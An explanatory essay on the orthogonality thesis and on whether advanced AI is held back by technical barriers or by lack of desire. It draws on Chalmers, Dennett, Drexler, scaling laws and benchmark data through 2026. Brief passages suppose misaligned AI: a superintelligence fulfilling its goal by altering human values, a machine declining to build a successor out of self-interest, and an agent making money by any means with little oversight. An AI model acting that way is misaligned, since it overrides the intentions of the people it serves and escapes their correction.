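# The orthogonality thesis and whether highly capable AI is hard to build or merely unwanted

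## Building a capable system, steering it and wanting it

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, knowing that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is very capable isn't enough to tell us what it will pursue. It might work for human welfare, or it might do nothing but count grains of sand.

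A different argument about whether highly capable AI will arrive at all is that people could build it with methods they already have or could develop, and the main obstacle is that too few of them want to. This argument from lack of desire has no canonical statement, and its proponents differ on which machine they mean and why people would not want it.

The two answer different questions, though they can look like rival views of how hard advanced AI is. There are four separate questions: whether a highly capable system can exist, whether people can build it with the effort available, whether they can make it pursue what they intend, and whether anyone wants it.

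### The basic terms

Capability, which most of the literature calls intelligence, is skill at finding actions that achieve a given goal, across many kinds of task. Bostrom describes it as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The philosopher David Chalmers gave nearly the same working definition in a public conversation with fellow philosopher Daniel Dennett, published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019). A friend who is good at getting things done can talk an airline into a refund, find a plumber on a Sunday and rent a flat in a full city. She could use the same skill to plan a surprise party or a burglary, and nobody could tell from the skill alone which she would choose. In ordinary speech, calling someone intelligent often suggests that they also have sensible aims, but the technical sense does not imply this.

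A definition of intelligence can also leave out consciousness. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, proposes for the sake of argument to measure intelligence wholly by behaviour. A machine with no inner experience could then count as highly intelligent, and its effects on the world would be just as large as those of a conscious machine that behaved the same way.

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. Gardening is a final goal for someone who simply loves it, and an instrumental goal for a neighbour who does it to help sell her house. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone cares about tax returns, but people with very different lives all file them because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. He uses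 the example to warn against the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist, because nobody feels such an urge to fill in a tax form. In this literature, a "goal" need not involve any feeling.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual work. A pocket calculator outperforms people at arithmetic but can do nothing else, whereas AGI would be more like a remote colleague who can handle bookkeeping, translation and contract disputes. Definitions vary, however. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists the types of definition that a 2023 Google DeepMind paper found in earlier work, including ones based on behaving convincingly like a person, learning new tasks, doing economically valuable work and being conscious.

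Any claim about whether people want AGI depends on how the term is defined. Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, treats "strong AI" and general AI as the same thing, and argues against making artificial conscious agents. A company that would pay a great deal for a tireless bookkeeper may have no interest in a conscious one, in which case it wants AGI only if the definition doesn't require consciousness.

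A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. The chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in medicine, law, engineering and persuasion. Chalmers requires it to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He distinguishes it from human-level AI, which by his definition need only match an average person, and from an intermediate level that exceeds the most intelligent person by some margin. Someone could want human-level AI and dread the other two.

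Steering, which researchers usually call alignment, means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Suppose parents tell a babysitter to have the children in bed by eight and keep them there. If the smoke alarm goes off at nine, they expect her to carry the children outside. A babysitter who kept them in bed would be following the instruction but not doing what the parents wanted. In Chalmers's example of the same failure in a machine, a superintelligence whose goal is to see human values fulfilled might achieve that goal by changing what humans value.

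### Four questions

Chalmers and Dennett disagree about much else, but they agree that a highly capable system can exist. Dennett argues that people are themselves made of smaller mechanisms, with no secret ingredient, so in principle other materials would do. Chalmers sorts the objections to one common argument for the possibility of AI, that engineers could copy the brain. An objector can say that the brain is more than a machine, that nobody will ever be able to reproduce its workings, or that a working copy still would not be intelligent. The philosopher John Searle took the last position in 1980, and measuring intelligence by behaviour sets his objection aside without refuting it.

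A system can be possible even if no one yet knows how to build it. In 2010 Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck to human-level AI was software, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He still thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would arrive before 2100.

He described a technical barrier, meaning an obstacle that more money, people and will would not remove without a new discovery. For example, no budget guarantees a cure for a disease that nobody understands. According to a 2025 *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon*, many scientists believe in such a barrier and say that no one will reach AGI without an idea beyond neural networks that find patterns in data. Claims of this kind contradict the argument from lack of desire.

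Bostrom separates steering a system from building one in a footnote. His thesis implies that nearly every pairing of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but not that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build one. The difficulty of steering may also depend on how the system is built. Chalmers points out that a programmer who writes a system by hand might write its goals in directly, whereas the makers of a system that learns can influence its final state only indirectly, through the starting point, the learning procedure and the behaviour they reward.

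Chalmers assumes that anyone with the capacity to do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. On that assumption, if people are able to build a machine but never do, the cause is either circumstances, such as a war, or motivation. Motivation can be the cause in two ways. People may simply not care to build the machine, or some people may use law, money or force to stop the rest. The difference matters because one determined enthusiast is enough to end general indifference but may not get past a ban.

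A lack of money is hard to classify as an obstacle to building or to wanting. Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources could count either as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there. In his conversation with Chalmers, Dennett gives the example of a bridge across the Atlantic, which he calls possible but far too expensive and foolish to attempt. Under the definition of a technical barrier above, the bridge counts as something people could build but do not want, because the obstacles are its price and pointlessness. Likewise, an obstacle to AI that enough money would remove is not a technical barrier, however large the sum.

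Whether people can build a capable system, whether they can steer it and whether they want it are logically independent questions, but in practice the answers affect one another. People may not want a machine because they doubt that anyone could steer it. A field that few people care about gets little money and makes few discoveries, so a lack of will can look like a lack of knowledge. The absence of a machine is therefore poor evidence about whether people lack the will or the knowledge to build it.

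### Where the two claims stand

According to the argument from lack of desire, people could build highly capable AI, but too few want to. This leaves open whether they could steer it. The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes it as a statement about the space of possible designs, with no bearing on whether any researcher would want to build a particular one. The thesis matters for steering because, if it holds, developers who give a machine the wrong goal cannot count on its intelligence to correct the mistake. How often developers would make that mistake is a separate question.

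The two claims are therefore logically independent, so either could be true without the other. Both would be true if people had everything they needed to build a superintelligence but chose not to, and such a machine could have had almost any goal. They could also both be false, if many people wanted to build the machine but lacked a necessary discovery, and every sufficiently intelligent system ended up with much the same goals.

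The table below sorts the possibilities by how hard a highly capable system is to build and how hard it is to steer, assuming that such a system can exist. "Easy" means that there is no technical barrier, though the work might still be slow and extremely expensive.

| | Easy to steer | Hard to steer |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to build** | People can have a capable system that does what they intend, if they choose to make one. | People can have a capable system before they know how to make it do what they intend. |
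| **Hard to build** | The system waits on a discovery, but once it exists its developers can direct it. | Building and steering each wait on a discovery, and the one for building may come first. |

Wanting has no row or column of its own because people might be eager for the machine or opposed to it in any of the four cases. If the argument from lack of desire is right, the world is in the upper row, but it could be in either column. The orthogonality thesis doesn't imply any particular cell. It allows for a superintelligence that cares about people and for one that cares only about the digits of pi.

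### Two readings of "lack of desire"

"Lack of desire" can mean that people do not want to build the machine, or that the machine itself has no desires, such as ambition or a fear of being switched off. The argument from lack of desire uses the first sense, which is the main subject here. The claim that the machine has no desires needs separate evidence, which would have to come from how such systems work rather than from what people will pay for or permit.

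A judgement about whether a system is desirable is easy to confuse with a specification for one, partly because both can appear in the same text. In his article, for example, Dennett writes that general AI is possible in principle but not desirable, which is a judgement about what people ought to want. Whether they do want it is a separate question, since people build plenty of undesirable things. He also gives a specification for what he would have engineers build instead: something like an oracle, with no conscience, no fear of death and no loves or hates to distract it.

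A route finder such as Google Maps fits one reading but not the other. Huge numbers of people want it, but it has no wants of its own. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. In the conversation with Dennett, Chalmers uses it to illustrate the kind of AI that Dennett favours. The opposite case is just as easy to imagine, since people might refuse to build a machine precisely because it would have aims of its own.

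The claim that a machine has no desires is also ambiguous, because "desire" can mean a feeling or merely a goal. A chess program presumably feels no longing to win, yet it picks moves that lead to winning. Chalmers assumes that advanced AI systems will have goals and preferences, though he allows that this may be a kind of anthropomorphism. A machine without feelings could still have a final goal in the sense defined above.

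## The argument that desire is missing, not technique

With every premise stated, the argument from lack of desire would run like this:

1. Human brains are physical systems, and they are intelligent, so intelligence is physically possible.
2. Methods that people already have, or could develop without a new discovery, are enough to build a highly capable AI.
3. Building one takes a large and sustained effort, which nobody is making.
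4. Nobody is making the effort because too few people want the result.
5. The main obstacle is therefore a lack of desire.

The claim about brains is nearly certain. Most of the argument's problems are in the claim about methods, which doesn't follow from the claim about brains, though it can seem to.

### From possible to known

Chalmers argues that every organ of the body, including the brain, appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws. Even some well-known critics of AI can accept this. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computer program could reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that such processes would still be physical, and that engineers could in principle build a device that uses them. To reject outright the claim that the brain is a machine, a critic has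 to hold that something beyond any mechanism helps to run it. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, though he does not regard the matter as settled.

The claim about methods needs much more support, because a working example in nature shows that a problem has a solution but not what the solution is. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. They could see that something heavier than air could fly, and many wanted to fly themselves, but they didn't know how to shape a wing or build a light enough engine.

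"People could build it" can mean that the laws of physics allow it, that people would eventually find a way, or that a competent team could draw up the plan now. Brains show only that physics allows it, while the argument depends on something close to a competent team being able to plan it now. If "reachable" methods include ones that depend on ideas nobody has had yet, the claim is true of almost anything possible, and the missing ideas are themselves a technical barrier.

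One way to bridge the gap is to copy the brain neuron by neuron, which would require little theory. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that nobody could design a system more intelligent than people without complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that a brute-force copy could come first, and researchers could then gain understanding by experimenting on it. He expected people to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for whatever internal structure remained, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates and meant them to be conservative. On this timetable, the method is far from ready and might take until about 2300. That is good support for the claim that highly capable AI is possible, and some support for the claim that it will eventually be built, but it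 doesn't show that only the will is lacking.

Another argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do the same much faster. But human existence alone can't show that intelligence was easy to evolve, a problem Carl Shulman and Bostrom examined in 2012. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises their reasoning, observers would find that intelligence evolved on their own planet whether it evolves on 1 Earth-like planet in 10 or on 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

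Whether the inference can be rescued depends partly on how people should reason about their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, with which Chalmers has some sympathy, a person should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose the two hypotheses above start out equally likely and each universe has the same number of planets. The easy hypothesis predicts 10⁹⁹⁹ times as many planets with intelligent life, so the assumption multiplies the odds in its favour by the same factor. Someone who rejects the assumption, and thinks the universe is big enough to contain at least one intelligent species under either hypothesis, has no such reason to favour the easy one.

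Evidence from other species largely avoids the dispute. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved some of the same abilities separately, and people would exist to notice whether or not that had happened. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". Chalmers was more cautious and relied on the evolutionary argument less than on the argument from copying the brain.

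Even if intelligence evolves easily, it takes hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, which does not give engineers a method for building it. In 2010 Chalmers listed brain emulation, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible routes to human-level AI. He doubted that direct programming would succeed, ruled out none of the others, and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Someone who is fairly confident that a route exists but can't say which one does not yet have a known method.

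### From missing effort to missing desire

If nobody is making a serious effort to build highly capable AI, the reason could be a lack of desire or a lack of confidence. An investor who would love to own such an AI will still keep her money if she expects the project to fail. Her caution is then a sign that she doubts the methods, not that she lacks desire. A better test of desire is how much she would pay if she were sure the AI would work.

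Many people can also want a discovery without anyone working on it. If everyone would benefit whether or not they helped pay for it, each may wait for someone else to pay.

A lack of effort also does not show that effort would be enough, since a field can lack both money and ideas. If a car has no fuel and no engine, an empty fuel gauge does not show that fuel is the main problem.

Proponents differ on why desire is missing, and therefore on what would remove the obstacle:

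| Why desire is missing | How people see the machine | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Too little funding and will | Enthusiasts think it worth having, but few sponsors care enough to pay. | A large and lasting budget |
| No need | It would add too little to what people and specialised software already do. | A task that only a general system does well or cheaply |
| Fear | It threatens jobs, beliefs or lives. | Reassurance, or a greater fear of what happens without it |
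| Prohibition | Some people want it, and others stop them. | The end of the ban, or a way around it |

### Too little funding and will

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel came close to asserting every premise. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The singularity usually means a runaway process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the Singularity Summit, a conference on the subject, that his ten-year forecast assumed people would really try.

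At the 2009 Summit he described a design that combined several approaches to AI and put several kinds of memory, such as memory for events and memory for skills, into one knowledge base. He said the project needed money and C++ programmers.

This supports the claim about methods only if Goertzel's design was nearly complete and mainly lacked labour. The magazine's reporter was sceptical. Goertzel spent a good part of his talk on ambiguity in natural language, a problem AI researchers had been trying to solve since the field began. If his design depended on a solution, funding alone may not have been enough to finish it, because he may also have needed a new discovery.

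His dates raise a further difficulty. *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes another of his titles, "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try", and in 2009 he said that he had seven years left. Ten years from 2006 and seven from 2009 both end in 2016, so he was counting down to a fixed date. But if he meant ten years of effort, the count should start only when the effort begins. A project still looking for money in 2009 would have needed almost as much time as in 2006, unless much of the work had been done in the meantime.

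In late 2014, Goertzel (2014) announced a collection of his essays from 2008 to 2011, titled *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try*. Reusing a title is not the same as making a new forecast, but anyone who believes the effort has not yet begun can keep repeating the ten-year forecast indefinitely.

The condition makes such a forecast hard to refute. "If people really try, it will happen within ten years" is false only if people really try for ten years and it doesn't happen. When nothing happens, a defender can answer that nobody really tried, or even treat the failure as proof of this. Every year without highly capable AI then seems to support the argument that desire is missing.

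A calculation with invented numbers shows how much protection a vague condition gives. Suppose that ten years of real effort would succeed with probability 0.9 if known methods are enough, and with probability 0.2 if a discovery is missing. Without real effort, the probability of success is zero. An observer initially considers the two cases equally likely.

If she is certain that the effort was real, the probability of failure was 0.1 with adequate methods and 0.8 without them, so her confidence in the methods should fall from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. If she thinks there was only an even chance that the effort was real, those probabilities rise to 0.55 and 0.9, and her confidence should fall only to about 38 per cent. She therefore learns less from a failure when she is less sure that anyone really tried.

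Goertzel could have made the forecast testable by specifying in advance how much money, how many people and which methods would count as really trying. If a project met that standard and its builders plainly wanted to succeed, but progress stopped until someone had a new idea, that would count against the claim that known methods were enough.

Success would need the same scrutiny, because a machine built after ten years of lavish funding supports the argument only if its makers used methods that were within reach at the start. If the money paid for an essential discovery, there was a technical barrier that the funding helped people overcome. Large-scale funding did eventually arrive, so the record of what it paid for is directly relevant.

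### No need

A person can also believe that AGI would work but see no reason to build it, because other systems would do the same job. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the most developed case of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed that advanced AI would take the form of many services, each performing a bounded task such as translation. Some services would develop new ones, so that together they could come to cover nearly everything an AGI might do, without one agent in charge.

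In a 2018 talk, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in his term "comprehensive AI services" has the same role as "general" in AGI (Effective Altruism, 2018). He avoided "AGI" because people who use it usually mean an AGI agent. In his view, agents are among the products the technology can supply, but the technology as a whole does not require one.

Drexler expected people to want superintelligent capabilities and to get them, but he thought a single general agent offered "no compelling value", because AI is useful for the services it delivers and different services call for different capabilities. He also expected strongly self-modifying agents to become easier to build even as people had less use for them. This is nearly the whole argument that desire is missing rather than technique, but it applies only to that kind of agent.

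Someone may build such an agent even if it has little value to society. An owner might pay a great deal for an agent that she could tell to make money by whatever means it found, with hardly any supervision, even if services already met every need of the productive economy. The case for specialised systems also weakens if a single learning method can handle most tasks cheaply.

Four years after his report, Drexler revised part of his argument. Large language models had shown that one underlying technology could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this significantly weakened his claim that a general agent would have to be more complex than a collection of services, though it did not settle the matter. He still saw little value in general agents, but he now thought people would probably build them.

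*On Artificial General Intelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the incentives more directly. It responded to the Future Fund, a philanthropy that had put the probability of AGI at 20 per cent by 2043 and 60 per cent by 2100. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, the fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of its probabilities past a set threshold.

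The post objects that asking when AGI will arrive makes it sound like an asteroid strike, when it will exist only if people choose to create it. This is a fair complaint about the forecasts, because a 60 per cent chance of AGI by 2100 doesn't show how much of the other 40 per cent reflects people being unable to build it and how much reflects them not wanting to.

The author doubted the incentives on the grounds that specialised AI succeeds because its tasks have clear standards of success. Developers can check whether a system correctly identifies cancer in a tissue sample. The author argued that they have no comparable standard for general intelligence, and that a machine can't learn what matters from grief or fear, as people do.

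A commenter argued that the economic incentives to build a general system are immense, and that such a system needs less data for each task. GPT-3, an early large language model, had learned only to predict the next word, yet it could translate, check spelling and play some chess. The author still wanted to know what the supposedly immense incentives were.

The commenter then asked whether the claim was that people shouldn't build AGI, that they can't, or that they won't because specialised systems will be more useful. The author answered that people could try but probably wouldn't get anything useful, and so shouldn't. The author also hoped that spreading doubts about AGI's value would make people less inclined to build it. The post was therefore partly meant to reduce the desire for AGI, which would hardly be necessary if people already didn't want it.

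The World of Weird Things post *why do we want to build a fully fledged a.g.i.?* treats building AGI as a question of return on investment. A medical implant or an expert system (a program that applies specialist knowledge) can prove its worth in lives saved or work done more efficiently. A sponsor of AGI might pay for decades of research without being able to tell whether the result was AGI or just another large expert system. The post calls the benefits of AGI "very, very nebulous at best" and questions whether anyone could build it at all.

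A blunter argument, which circulated online in 2019, is that AGI would be useless because the world already has more than seven billion general intelligences. Most of them would work for under two dollars an hour, and hardly anyone complains of a shortage of people. On this view, a few brilliant machines wouldn't change much either, because a lack of intelligence isn't what holds progress back. Even a genius in the Bronze Age could not have made steel without hotter furnaces and a supply of iron. Similarly, a machine's superb design for a spaceship could not be built without rare metals, factories and people willing to give up resources for it.

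A critic of this argument conceded that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and that physical bottlenecks would eventually slow an AGI. But the comparison with hired workers assumes that an AGI would match a human worker's speed, price and ability to cooperate. An AGI that was much faster, cheaper or better at working in large teams could transform the world even if it were no smarter than an ordinary person.

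The critic also thought the argument proved too much. If resources are the bottleneck, ordinary machine learning shouldn't help much either, yet the argument's proponent expected it to bring tremendous progress. The critic has the better case. Low wages show that ordinary human labour is plentiful in some places, but not how much an employer would pay to get a year's work done within a week.

Besides need, the 2019 argument also includes doubts about whether anyone could define or test superhuman intelligence. Developers can check a system that detects cancer against confirmed diagnoses. A system that proposes cures is harder to test, because if the patient dies, nobody can find out whether another treatment would have worked. Simulating the patient is far beyond current computers, according to the argument, and few people would fund real trials for huge numbers of unproven systems.

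If those doubts are right, part of the obstacle is technical. Of the sceptics who doubt that people need such a machine, only Drexler was confident that people could build it.

### Fear

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and predicted that people would resist them. He said that building them would meet "great opposition" unless religious toleration had advanced a long way since Galileo's time. He also expected opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying.

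Turing predicted that the machines would meet opposition, but not that the opponents would win. He also assumed for the sake of argument that the machines were possible, so his remark is not evidence that he thought the technique was ready and public feeling was the only obstacle.

Chalmers thought motivational obstacles were the most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion, although he found it far from obvious that anything would prevent one. He called one such obstacle disinclination. As human-level AI draws closer, most people may find that they do not want to create it or go beyond it, perhaps because they are frightened or simply not interested.

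Chalmers was forecasting what might stop people once they had the capacity, so he was not endorsing the argument from lack of desire, although this sounds that way out of context. In 2010 he thought that the right algorithms were still missing. Someone could accept his forecast and still believe that a technical barrier was the main obstacle at the time.

Chalmers also allowed that a system more intelligent than any human might decline to create a successor, either because its designers had made it that way or because it realised that a successor would not be in its interests. One could reply that a single machine with a strong preference for building better machines would be enough to keep the process going. Chalmers accepted that this may well be right if such a machine comes first, but if other machines come before it, they might be able to control it.

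### Prohibition

Fear can also lead people to stop others from building a machine, which Chalmers calls active prevention. A ban is an awkward case for the argument from lack of desire, because a ban would be pointless if nobody wanted the machine. The obstacle is then a conflict between people who want the machine and people who don't, and the strength of that obstacle depends on each side's power as well as its size.

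A successful ban would also make the argument harder to test, because nobody would be allowed to try building the machine and find out whether known methods were enough. Supporters of the ban could believe they had prevented a disaster when the project would have failed anyway.

Chalmers thought it entirely possible to prevent human-level AI, but doubted that prevention would last indefinitely. He had discussed with cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might try to prevent it for fear of an intelligence explosion. Their consensus was that it would not, because holding back would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers added that there might even be an arms race once governments understood what was at stake.

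## What the record shows about technical difficulty

A ban or an arms race matters only if somebody can build highly capable AI. The argument that such AI is merely unwanted assumes that known or reachable methods are enough to build it. If they are, AI systems should get better when people spend more money, hire more researchers and run more computers, and improvement should slow when they cut back. If there is a technical barrier, extra effort would bring less and less improvement until somebody made a discovery. Progress would then pick up again, perhaps without any increase in spending.

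The early history of AI looks more like evidence of a technical barrier. For decades the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programs reason by applying explicit logical rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that it was bound to fail because human thought doesn't follow a logical pattern. Landgrebe and Smith hold in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that he was right from the beginning. Symbolic AI did stall, and today's language systems instead use neural networks that learn from examples. But funding for AI also collapsed more than once, so technical difficulty may not be the only cause of the stall.

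In 2010, Chalmers thought no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, dates from 2017. If highly capable AI required it, Goertzel lacked more than money and programmers in 2009. But the premise could have been false then and still be true now, so the recent record is the better test.

### Scaling laws

Much of the confidence that effort now buys progress comes from scaling laws. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate the size of a training run to how well the resulting model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more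 than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Making the model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much compute (total calculation) and lowers the loss to about 1.81. The avoidable part of the loss, the amount above 1.69, roughly halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. Other researchers later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants but a curve of the same shape.

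On this formula, progress requires no discovery, but halving the avoidable loss again would take roughly another hundredfold increase in training compute. The formula also describes how well a model predicts, not what it can do. Nobody can use it to work out how low the loss must be before a model could run a laboratory, so the loss could keep falling smoothly while some important ability never appeared.

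Companies seldom publish the losses of their largest models, so the formula is hard for outsiders to check. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same. Pretraining is the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity is loss on a different scale, and the two losses in the example correspond to perplexities of about 7 and 6.

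The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI measured a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in September with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164.

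These figures show no stall. However, they support scaling laws only indirectly, because developers have also changed their methods. Since late 2024 they have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The index shows that developers' combined efforts kept improving models, but not that larger pretraining runs alone would have been enough.

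### Compute and better methods

Better methods let developers reach the same loss with less compute. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Together, these gains are equivalent to increasing compute about 15-fold a year without improving the methods.

Because the factors multiply, logarithms are the natural way to divide the gain between them. Compute's share is log 5 divided by log 15, or about 59 per cent. The split is sensitive to the estimate of efficiency, which is harder to measure than compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, compute's share is log 5 divided by log 30, or about 47 per cent.

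The compute share includes some discovery, because compute grows partly through better chips, which take ideas as well as money to develop. If a company triples its spending and each dollar buys 1.67 times as much computing as before, its compute rises fivefold, but spending accounts for only 68 per cent of the logarithmic gain. Efficiency research, which produces the other share, uses a great deal of compute, because researchers test a new training method by training models with and without it. The split therefore can't be used to predict what would happen if compute stopped growing, since efficiency gains would probably slow as well.

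On either estimate, improved methods account for a large part of each year's progress. A defender of the argument from lack of desire can reply that these improvements are a result of effort, because paid researchers produce them year after year. That reply is fair as long as the improvements keep coming, but a defender who makes it concedes that the methods available at the start of the period were not enough to produce the later progress.

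AI is now also used to develop AI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was sure that faster growth in compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

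Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure at its own laboratory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. The accounts differ on why progress sped up, or whether it sped up by much, but none describes a stall.

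### Measured capability

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-workers (2025) defined it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. They timed human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to find the task length at which each model succeeds 50 per cent of the time. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

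In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. With the new tasks, the doubling time came out at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these approximate horizons:

| Model | Release | 50 per cent time horizon |
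|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (95 per cent interval: 5 to 66 hours) |

According to METR (2026), a 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on work that would take a person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for that long, and models usually finish much faster than people.

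The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because finding a model's limit requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks METR had. If horizons double every four months, going from 5 hours to 66 would take about 15 months. In May 2026, METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks METR then had. Estimates of long horizons also depend more on statistical choices. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, horizons fell by up to 20 per cent for recent models and changed less for older ones.

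Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Part of the rise in time horizons between GPT-4 and o1 was easier than it looks on METR's chart, and the rise since then has been harder.

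METR published new results on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

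One explanation is reinforcement learning. A computer can check a proof or run a program within seconds, and so can reward a model for thousands of correct attempts, but it takes much longer to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice. This may be a technical barrier, but weak performance at one date can't establish that. If there is a barrier, scores on these tasks should stay flat while spending rises, and METR has only just begun to measure those scores.

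ARC-AGI-3 tests a different ability, which is working out the rules and aim of small interactive games by playing them without instructions. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent for the models available at its launch in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reported that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent the same day on another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The lower score is the one to compare with those of other companies' models. The 37-point gap shows how much a score can depend on the engineering around the model.

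AI has improved fastest in mathematics. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. The best model at the time solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra had solved 97.6 per cent and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch corrected errors in many of the problems in June 2026 and cut the set from 50 to 43. These changes can't explain most of the rise.

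In November an Anthropic mathematician claimed to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unsolved since 1859. thezvi treats the hypothesis as proved and reports that Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If it holds up, it's hard to argue that current methods can only rearrange what people already know.

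### Performance on real work

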